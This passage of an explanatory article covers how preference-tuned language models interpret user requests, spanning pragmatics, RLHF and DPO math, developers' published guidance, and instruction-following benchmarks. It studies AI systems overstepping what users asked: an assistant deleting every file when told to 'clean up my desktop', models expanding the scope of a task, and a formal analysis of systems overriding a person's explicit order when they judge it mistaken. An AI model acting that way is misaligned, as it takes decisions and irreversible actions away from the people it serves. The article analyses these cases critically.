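# How preference-tuned language models interpret and follow user requests

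## What does it mean for a language model to follow a request?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants and coding tools run on language models that have been trained further, much of it using judgements about which of two responses people prefer. Users address these systems in ordinary language, with questions, orders, hints and half-finished complaints. To follow a request, a system has to work out what the person is asking for and then do it. It can fail at either step, for example by correctly answering a question the person didn't ask.

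Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, includes the sentence "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" If a programmer types it under thirty lines of code, a language model could interpret it in several ways. It could take "suggest" literally and list changes, such as using a dictionary or dropping the inner loop. It could treat the sentence as a polite instruction to improve the function and return an edited file. It could also reply only "yes", which is grammatically a correct answer because the sentence has the form of a question about ability. If it gave general advice about short functions and clear names, it would be answering a different question, roughly "how does one write good functions?"

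Three terms help distinguish these responses. The explicit request is what the user's words ask for, including any stated constraints. The inferred intent is what the user probably wants, judging from the words and the context. A literal reading follows the words and adds nothing the user left unsaid. Here the explicit request, by the ordinary conventions of English, is for suggestions, while the strictest literal reading yields only the "yes". The inferred intent depends on the setting. In a chat window with no access to the file, it is probably the same as the explicit request. In a code editor where the model can change the file itself, the intent is much less clear, and Anthropic gives developers wording that steers its models toward suggesting changes or making them.

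### How people get from words to requests

People settle such cases all the time without noticing, and pragmatics, the study of language use, has an account of how. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that each party to a conversation assumes the other is contributing what its purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the listener needs and no more, Quality means being truthful, Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear. When a remark taken at face value seems to break a maxim, the listener usually looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative, which Grice called an implicature.

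Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, apply this to what people type to chatbots. One of their examples is "I don't know how to start this assignment". Grammatically, it reports the user's state of mind, but the report alone would have no point, so a cooperative listener hears a request for guidance.

That remark is also an indirect speech act, the second relevant idea from pragmatics. A speech act is what someone does in saying something, such as asserting, asking, promising or ordering. An indirect speech act has the form of one act but performs another, as when a question functions as a request. The philosopher John Searle explained how this works. Each kind of act has felicity conditions, which *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) defines as the criteria an utterance must satisfy for the act to succeed. One condition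 on a request is that the listener be able to carry it out, so a speaker who asks about that ability when the answer is obvious is making the request. The programmer knows that a coding assistant can suggest changes, so the plain "yes" is useless. Relation rules out the lecture in much the same way.

Choosing between the list and the edited file is harder. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) describes how listeners draw on what a speaker chose not to say. For example, "some of the apples are red" conveys that some are not, because the speaker could have said "all". Similarly, the programmer wrote "suggest" when they could have written "change this function", which is evidence that they want to look before anything changes. But people also soften orders out of politeness, and "suggest" may be one more softener on top of "can you", so the wording alone doesn't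 settle which response the programmer wants.

People usually work out what a request means from common ground, the information they share, including social norms, the goal of the task, general knowledge and what they have said so far. Fried and colleagues give the example of a cook who asks a helper to pass the knife when a butter knife, a bread knife and a steak knife are within reach. A helper who can see what is on the chopping board rarely needs to ask which one. A model that has only the typed message has less context than the helper, though in a dialogue it can ask.

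All of this treats the user's message as a speech act, which is uncontroversial. Whether a model performs speech acts of its own is disputed, and *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites philosophers who argue that it does not. A model can read a request correctly whether or not they are right.

### Why a model may not answer at all

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, does not directly reward following requests. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in enormous quantities of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model with only this training treats a request as the opening of a document, and in real documents the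 text after a request is often something other than an answer.

The same OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's large 2020 model, in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. They also showed it a short program and asked what a certain list in the code was for, and it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. Both outputs are plausible continuations of the text, the first as a list of writing exercises and the second as an exam question. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well continue with similar phrases.

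A pretrained model can also respond badly to a request even when it has learned the relevant facts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the methods described below, prompts the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, but then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009, because it has not learned to stop after the answer. Given the programmer's sentence, a pretrained model might produce good suggestions, a line thanking everyone in advance, or the next question on the forum.

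### From continuing text to answering

The remedy comes in stages. The standard way to explain them is still the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose responses their labellers preferred to GPT-3's.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, who wrote the responses they thought a good assistant should give. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from both customers and the labellers themselves. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now a request followed by a suitable answer. This teaches the model that requests get answers and what an answer looks like. But the model learns to reproduce one particular response to each request, and gets no information about which other responses would have been nearly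 as good and which would have been terrible.

Preference tuning supplies that information by training the model on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked a labeller to rank between four and nine responses that the fine-tuned model had produced for the same prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six, and each pair records only which response ranked higher. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score.

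The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y_1)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_1)} + e^{\,r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a labeller chooses one response over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring response has a probability of about 73% if the gap is one point and about 88% if it is two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

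Since all comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, adding the same amount to every score for that prompt doesn't change any of them. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that training establishes only that one response should outscore another to the same prompt, not whether either is good in absolute terms. If every response a labeller saw for the programmer's sentence was a lecture on code style, the reward model learns to score the best lecture highest. A label also doesn't record why the labeller preferred a response. A labeller who ranks the edited file above the list may have thought that the user wanted an edit, or may have found the code in the file better.

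In the last step the language model itself changes. It produces responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including odd responses on which the reward model's scores are unreliable because it never saw anything like them in training. So the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

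$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of $\pi$'s responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that difference.

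In the exact best solution to this objective, each response's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{\,r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that for the programmer's sentence, the starting model gives the list 60% of the time, the edited function 30% and the lecture 10%, and the reward model scores them 1, 2 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives the list 41% of the time, the edit 56% and the lecture 3%. With $\beta = 10$, the shares hardly change, to 59%, 32% and 9%. So the model's usual reading of "can you suggest" can change from advice to action because labellers preferred action on average, without anyone writing a rule about what "suggest" means.

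*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method that needs no separate reward model. It inverts that exact solution. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by the scores, then the scores can be computed from the two models: $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the loss can be computed directly from the preference pairs. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Training requires no reinforcement learning loop and no newly generated responses. It still relies on the same judgements, so any gaps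 in what they cover remain.

Developers now usually add another training stage, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It applies to tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as a sum or code that has to pass tests. It mostly doesn't cover requests like the programmer's, because no program can check what the programmer meant by "improve".

### Whose reading the model learns

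Ouyang and colleagues told their contract labellers to infer, as best they could, what the author of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The labellers had not written the customers' prompts, and they could not see where a prompt came from or what the customer would do with the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a labeller's interpretation could differ from what the user meant. Such tuning therefore instils an average of many labellers' best guesses about what many strangers wanted. Those guesses are probably good for most requests. Skipping the very unclear prompts seems more of a problem, because the right response to them may have been a clarifying question.

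### Five ways to miss

A response can miss a request in at least five ways. The programmer's sentence, with small additions, is enough to illustrate them.

- *Too literal a reading.* The model replies "Yes, I can."
- *Question substitution*, answering a related question in place of the one the user asked. The model explains the principles of clean code and never mentions the function.
- *Scope expansion*, doing the task and adding work that the user did not request. The model lists its suggestions, then applies them and rewrites the tests as well.
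- *Partial fulfilment.* The user asks for changes that keep the function's arguments as they are, and half the suggestions add a new argument.
- *Guessing where a question was needed.* The user meant "easier to read", nothing in the message shows it, and the model spends the whole answer on speed.

Question substitution and partial fulfilment are different failures, though they can look alike because both leave the user without something they asked for. A response that partially fulfils a request may attempt the right task but break a constraint, whereas question substitution means doing the wrong task, even if the response respects every constraint. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers record separately whether a response failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in that instruction.

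The other boundaries depend on how one interprets the request. Suppose a programmer asks for suggestions and the model returns an edited file. Someone who goes by the explicit request will count this as scope expansion, while someone who goes by the inferred intent may count it as a success and would have considered a bare list of suggestions too literal.

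## How literally should a model take a request?

Whether the edited file is a success depends on what a model should aim for, and researchers and developers have proposed several answers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted them into instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal in their behavior, the preferences they would have if they were well informed, interests, and values. The table applies each to the programmer who asked for suggestions.

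| Target | What the system tries to deliver | What the programmer might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | A list of suggestions |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | The list, or an edited function if "suggest" was only politeness |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behavior shows they prefer | An edited function, if they have always accepted edits before |
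| Informed preferences | What the person would want if they knew the relevant facts | News that a standard library already does the job |
| Interests | What is good for the person | Hints, if working it out alone would teach them more |
| Values | What moral beliefs and principles call for | An objection, if the function tracks people without their consent |

Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants systems to follow instructions extremely literally. He doesn't think following people's intentions is enough either. Some instructions, such as "do what is best for everyone", refer directly to people's values, so a system can't carry them out without some understanding of those values. Systems will also face situations for which nobody gave an instruction or formed an intention. And a clear intention can still be mistaken. The position paper *Towards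 Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) describes Gabriel as favoring values as the best available goal.

The drawback of moving down the table is that, by the fifth row, the system needs a theory of what is good for the person, and the person may reject that theory. The first two rows concern what the person said and meant, which the person can confirm or deny.

### What OpenAI asked of its labellers

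Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to act on users' intentions. They counted following the instruction as the explicit intention and assumed that users also have implicit ones, such as getting a truthful and harmless answer.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" defines a helpful response, in its guidance for judging the finished models, as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A prompt might state the task outright ("Write a story about a wise frog") or supply only the story's first line, leaving the labeller to infer that the user wants the rest. The guidance gives credit for "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." If an instruction is too confusing, a good response asks for clarification and explains what is confusing.

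The guidance also limits how much a model may fill in. If the user pastes an email and asks for a polite reply, the reply shouldn't say that the user is busy this week but free next weekend, because nothing in the prompt supports that. But if the user asks for an email to Socrates, the model can invent details because the task requires it. In borderline cases, the labellers had to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

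I would not call any of this literalism. The line about mis-asked questions gives labellers a lot of latitude, and a labeller who misjudges what the user meant to ask will give credit for an answer to a different question.

The labellers who produced the training data worked from earlier versions of the instructions, which ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations.

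### What the developers now ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both companies reject a purely literal reading of requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The assistant has arguably done what the user said, since an empty desktop is clean, but OpenAI lists this under "misaligned goals". The company says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

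In the section titled "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions", OpenAI wants the assistant to consider the literal wording, the underlying intent and the context, including the user's history when available. Sometimes the user gives no instruction. A user who pastes an error message probably wants an explanation, and one who pastes code with failing tests probably wants a fix. If the intent stays unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI also wants the assistant to start by assuming that a stranger's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person.

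OpenAI is much stricter about actions. An assistant may advise a user about a difficult situation with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. It must stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. The product can set that scope. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has turned on automatic code changes asks for a fix to a memory leak, so the assistant edits the file directly. The same setting would largely settle the programmer's case.

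This wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions in the *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the section on letter and spirit, but both refer to small edits without listing them.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks for a synonym of "happy", for example, replying with only one can be too literal, because the user may have hoped to choose from a few. Someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

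Anthropic then separates several things a user may want beyond the immediate result. A programmer who asks for one bug fix also wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. The programmer expects the code to stay in the same language, though they might not think to say so. They are also entitled to decide how the bug is fixed, so Claude can voice a concern about the method but should still attempt the fix as asked. Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and says Claude should ask for clarification only when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

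OpenAI and Anthropic give their models similar guidance on ordinary requests but differ more in how they justify it. OpenAI ranks instructions and sets default rules, partly because defaults make behavior more predictable. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules and accepts that this makes behavior somewhat less predictable. Both companies state that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, and how deployed products interpret requests has to be tested separately.

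### When inference beats obedience

The companies' examples make inference look like common sense. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) defends inference formally and also shows when it fails. The paper compares a robot that always follows a person's orders with robots that treat the orders as evidence of what the person prefers. People sometimes order the worse of two options, and a robot with a perfect model of the person can do better than the obedient one by allowing for those mistakes.

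A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose that either a list of suggestions (A) or an edited file (B) would serve the programmer better, and that programmers name the better option 70% of the time. This programmer orders A. Before reading the order, the system gave A a probability of only 0.2 of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of information:

$$P(A\text{ better}\mid \text{order }A)=\frac{0.2\times 0.7}{0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.3}=\frac{0.14}{0.38}\approx 0.37$$

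Even after the programmer orders A, B has a 0.63 probability of being the better option, so the system overrides the order and edits the file. An order for B would only have raised that probability, so the system delivers B whatever the programmer types. If the prior of 0.2 for A is right, this policy picks the better option 80% of the time, compared with 70% for always obeying.

Now suppose the right prior was 0.6, because these programmers like to look before anything changes. Then the same order should have led to a very different conclusion:

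$$P(A\text{ better}\mid \text{order }A)=\frac{0.6\times 0.7}{0.6\times 0.7+0.4\times 0.3}=\frac{0.42}{0.54}\approx 0.78$$

The system is wrong in 78% of the cases where it overrides an order for A, although it calculates that it should be wrong in only 37%. Over all orders, it picks the better option 40% of the time. Obeying every order would pick the better option 70% of the time, because obedience doesn't use a prior and so isn't affected by a bad one. With these numbers, a system with a correct model of the person is right ten percentage points more often than an obedient one, and a system with the wrong model is right thirty points less often.

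The user's reliability matters as much as the prior. In this two-option setting, the system should override an order only if its prior for the ordered option is lower than the programmer's error rate, here 0.3. If programmers named the better option 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and a system with the same prior of 0.2 would obey. Asking the programmer to confirm can also help. If the programmer repeats the order for A, and the second order is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the probability that A is the better option rises from 0.37 to 0.58 and the system complies.

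Milli and co-authors studied robots whose model of a person leaves out some of the features the person might care about. Such a robot obeys less than it should. Suppose a programmer wants to see changes first because a colleague owns the file. A system that represents only speed and readability cannot represent that reason, so the order looks like a mistake. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, and it still does better than one that obeys blindly. The researchers conclude that a designer who wants a robot to err towards obedience should give it a more complex model of the person.

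They also propose a warning sign for a robot that estimates a person's preferences by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the preferences that would make the orders so far most probable. Such a robot should nearly always obey the first order, because some set of preferences will usually make that order sensible. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it can fall back on obedience.

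These results apply only partly to language models, because the robot in the formal setting knows what the order is and has to decide whether to carry it out, while a chat assistant often has to work out what the order was. An assistant that edits the file because it reads "suggest" as a polite "change" is interpreting the order, but one that edits it because it believes the programmer chose badly is disobeying. The calculation is the same in both cases, but disobedience is much harder to defend to the programmer.

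### Are preferences the right target?

The formal argument assumes that a system should satisfy the person's preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that the preferences people reveal through their choices are not enough. A click on a link doesn't prove that the link helped the person. Preferences can be underspecified, misinformed or harmful. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. The position paper on bidirectional alignment adds that people have preferences about how others behave, and it is far from obvious that an assistant should act on those.

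Zhi-Xuan and co-authors object more fundamentally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences fail to capture the rich content of human values, and that a single scale of utility neglects values a person can't measure against each other. They propose aligning an AI system with normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having its stakeholders negotiate those standards. On this view, the right response to the programmer's request depends on what a good coding assistant should do when someone says "suggest". A standard against changing files without permission could apply even if most programmers would have welcomed the change.

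The objection is strong as an account of what assistants should aim at, and the developers already rely on roles to some extent. OpenAI compares its assistant to a conscientious employee, and Anthropic compares the businesses that deploy Claude to a relatively trusted employer. But an assistant with a role still has to infer what people mean, as a good employee does. Preferences are also easier to collect than values, because a labeller can record a preference by choosing between two responses. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes defining them as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely means to something else. Researchers could then ask people which criteria guided their past choices.

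### For and against taking people at their word

In its serious form, literalism is the view that a model should do what the words of a request ordinarily mean and add as little as possible. Few people would take it so far that a model answers "yes" to "can you suggest some changes?"

One argument for interpreting requests literally is predictability. If "suggest" never leads to an edit, a programmer can rely on that and reword the request when they want something else. Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make a model's behavior easier to predict and check, and make the model harder to manipulate. The counterargument is that people predict a listener's behavior by assuming the listener will understand them. Nobody who types "clean up my desktop" expects to lose their files, so a system that took the request literally and deleted them would surprise the user. This counterargument works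 well when nearly everyone means the same thing by a request, but it is much weaker for "suggest", which reasonable programmers use to mean different things.

Literalism also makes it easier to say who is responsible. When a system does what it was told, a bad result traces back to the request, but a system that acts on its guess about the user has made part of the decision itself. Defenders of inference can answer that a system may state its guesses. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks the user to correct them before it books anything. This addresses most of the concern, but it takes some of the user's time and helps only if the system recognizes that it is making an assumption.

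The argument from respect for the user's choice seems to me the hardest to answer.

People are entitled to make decisions about their own work, including bad ones, and they may have reasons they never typed. A model that overrides them because it predicts they would be happier with something else treats their decision as merely imperfect evidence of what they want. Defenders of inference are right that, when a request is unclear, holding someone to a clumsy phrase is no more respectful. But that argument doesn't apply once the meaning is clear, and Anthropic's rule for the disputed bug fix, that the model should say what is wrong with the plan and then follow it, looks right.

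The main argument for inference is that people don't state most of what they want. Half of the brainstorming prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected were no longer than 36 tokens, and half of the open questions were no longer than 18. Labellers found explicit constraints, apart from safety ones, in only about 26% of the prompts used to train the reward model. Yet they marked just 8% of those prompts as ambiguous, so they evidently felt able to infer the rest. No user could list every expectation, such as that code should stay in the same language.

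A literalist can accept all of this and point out that most of the filling in relies on conventions that nearly everyone shares. A model doesn't need a theory of this particular programmer to keep the programming language the same. The 8% figure also measures how confident the labellers were, and they could not check their guesses with the people who wrote the prompts. They could have been confident and wrong, like the system with the wrong prior in the example above.

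How much a model should infer therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a chat assistant offers three words for "happy" to someone who wanted one, the user loses a second. If a model deletes files the user wanted to keep, they may be gone for good. OpenAI applies this reasoning even to an explicit order. In its example of a good response to a request to delete old promotional emails, the assistant proposes archiving them instead, so that the user can recover them, and waits for the user to agree.

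## How is compliance with explicit instructions scored?

A model should at least do what the user explicitly asked, however much else it should infer, and compliance with explicit instructions is the easiest part to measure. If a user asks for at most 200 words, a grader can count them without guessing what the user meant. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses, can then apply the same test to every model.

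Some instruction-following benchmarks use programs to check verifiable constraints, which are instructions that code can check, such as a word limit. Others give each prompt a rubric, a list of separate yes-or-no criteria for the response, and usually have a language model judge whether the response meets each one.

### Checking with a program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the standard benchmark of the first kind. It tests only 25 types of constraint, all of which a short program can check, such as including or avoiding certain words, containing a set number of bullet points, using no commas, or ending with an exact phrase. This was meant to avoid human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model graders, which are only as reliable as the underlying model. It was also meant to exclude instructions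 like "write with a funny tone", on which reasonable graders disagree.

The researchers built 541 prompts in four steps. First, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task, such as writing an essay. Then they used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. Next, they used a language model to rephrase the prompts so that the test would not measure familiarity with a single wording. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

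Even simple checks can fail a response that most people would accept. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the exact match. IFEval's strict score counts this as a failure. Its loose score also checks seven variants of the response, made by removing the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and accepts the response if the original or any variant passes. Removing the first or last line helps when a model opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a response that exceeded the word limit.

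### Counting constraints or counting prompts

When a prompt has several constraints, the score also depends on the unit of counting. IFEval's name for a single constraint is an instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model satisfied, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which it satisfied every constraint. If there are $N$ prompts, prompt $i$ has $m_i$ constraints, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 when the response satisfies constraint $j$ of prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

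$$A_{\text{instruction}}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} v_{ij}}{\sum_{i} m_i}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{j} v_{ij}$$

If a model answers three prompts with three, two and one constraints and misses one constraint, it has satisfied five of six, so instruction-level accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The prompt with the miss fails and the other two pass, so prompt-level accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. A second miss lowers instruction-level accuracy to 4/6 wherever it occurs. Prompt-level accuracy stays at 2/3 if both misses are in the same prompt and falls to 1/3 if they are in different ones.

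Accuracy can be measured per prompt or per instruction, and strictly or loosely, which gives four scores for the same responses. In late 2023, GPT-4's strict accuracy was 76.9% per prompt and 83.6% per instruction, and its loose accuracy was 79.3% and 85.4%. Some researchers report only one of these scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would give GPT-4 81.3%. The same model would score more than four points lower in a paper that reported only strict prompt-level accuracy.

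### Constraints outside the usual list

A high IFEval score can mean that a model follows constraints in general, or only that it has practised the 25 constraints IFEval tests. The second is a real possibility because developers have generated training data from IFEval's list of constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) cites the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B as an example. It also notes that many leading models score above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as two billion parameters.

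IFBench tests 58 new constraints. The researchers asked language model users which constraints they had tried, and wrote others by hand to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short program could check. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The researchers attached the constraints to real users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, using only prompts left out of the public release. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint made sense with its prompt, and the final set has 300 prompts.

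GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and co-authors conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints, learning those particular constraints rather than the general skill. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove this on its own, because the researchers also chose hard constraints for IFBench. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is probably harder than avoiding commas, even for a model that has practised neither. A training experiment provides better evidence. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types raised IFEval scores but had less effect on IFBench scores.

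IFBench's constraints were new to models in July 2025, but they have been public since then, so later models may have trained on them. Scores are still modest. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, on IFBench. Strict prompt-level accuracy ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. With 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

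### Checking with a rubric

A simple program can't reliably check compliance with many explicit instructions, such as to make a letter suitable for a nervous ten-year-old or to keep the persona of a tour guide. *InFoBench* (2024) handles such instructions by dividing each one into yes-or-no questions. For example, one of its instructions is to write a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews. A grader might then check whether the response is a questionnaire and whether it would help someone write a review.

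The benchmark's score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions, the same calculation as instruction-level accuracy. The dataset has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions, an average of 4.5 per instruction. Every question counts equally, so failing to produce a questionnaire lowers the score no more than missing a minor detail. *TOWER* (2024), which reuses the dataset, arranges the questions in a tree to weight them.

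He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had human experts write both the prompts and the rubrics. The benchmark has 1,645 dialogues in three groups:

- 402 single requests, each with at least six instructions and an average of 7.4 criteria.
- 736 conversations in which instructions carry over from earlier turns, with an average of 7.7 turns and 6.1 criteria.
- 507 conversations governed by a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything, with an average of 11.2 turns and 9.8 criteria.

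OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and a response passes only if it meets all of them, which is equivalent to prompt-level accuracy. GPT-5 had the highest average over the three groups, 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 68.4%. All three models did better on single requests than on either kind of conversation. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single requests and about 73% of the conversations in each of the other two groups.

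The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so 77.9% measures performance on difficult cases and probably understates how often GPT-5 satisfies ordinary requests. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, and each prompt's author wrote its criteria. Both choices keep the rubric close to what the author wanted, but avoiding ambiguity excludes requests like the programmer's "can you suggest some changes", where the difficulty is working out what the user wants.

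### Several constraints over several turns

Xu and co-authors built ComplexIF from earlier benchmarks. Its verifiable part has 1,245 tasks and 2,132 constraints drawn from IFBench, and its rubric part has 1,471 tasks and 10,003 criteria modelled on those in AdvancedIF.

For the verifiable part, a language model extracted topics from existing requests, and another model, playing the user, planned a conversation of four to ten user turns on each topic. The researchers had one to three constraints written into those turns, and a program discarded any task if the rewriting had changed a number or a quoted phrase. A strong model then played the assistant and wrote up to eight versions of the final response. The researchers kept the task only if at least one version satisfied every constraint, which shows that the task is possible. For the rubric part, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and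 criteria modeled on those in AdvancedIF, and the researchers filtered them similarly. The tested model writes only the final response, but every constraint from earlier turns still applies.

The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each of seven models, out of the 14 tested, satisfied every requirement. The rubric scores are averages over three model judges.

| Model | Verifiable, one constraint | Verifiable, three constraints | Verifiable, all tasks | Rubric, all tasks |
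|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 31.6 | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6 | 12.1 | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 10.2 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 55.4 |

More constraints lower the score mainly because there are more chances to fail. The 14 models passed an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while the share of individual constraints they satisfied stayed between 33% and 40%. If a model satisfied each constraint independently with probability $q$, it would satisfy all $k$ with probability $q^k$. The models do better than that, by about three points with two constraints and six with three, because failures cluster in the same tasks.

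ComplexIF varies the length of conversations and adjusts for the type of constraint. Length made no detectable difference between four and ten turns, and models satisfied constraints from the first turn as often as recent ones. AdvancedIF's lower scores for conversations don't show that models forget earlier constraints, because that benchmark compares different prompts written for different purposes. Much longer conversations may be harder, and Xu and co-authors cite a benchmark in which accuracy falls over 50 turns.

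The table isn't enough to establish which company's model follows instructions best. The proprietary models reasoned before answering, and the open-weight models in the table did not. When the researchers turned reasoning on for Qwen3.5 27B in a separate test, its verifiable score rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's score in the table. For the rubric part, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, produced the responses used to decide which tasks to keep, and served as one of the three judges. The other two judges also ranked it first, so its lead doesn't depend on its own votes, but the task selection may still have favored it. Newer models have also come out since these tests.

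A strict check can also fail a response for something the user might never notice. In one conversation, a user working on a poem asked for the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed the whole task even though it had satisfied the user's other constraint.

### Does the score survive a change of wording?

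IFEval puts each request to a model in one form, but users phrase things as they like. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested whether a model that passes a prompt also passes close variants of it. They expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten, consisting of the original and nine variants that a language model wrote:

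- Three reword the request and change nothing else.
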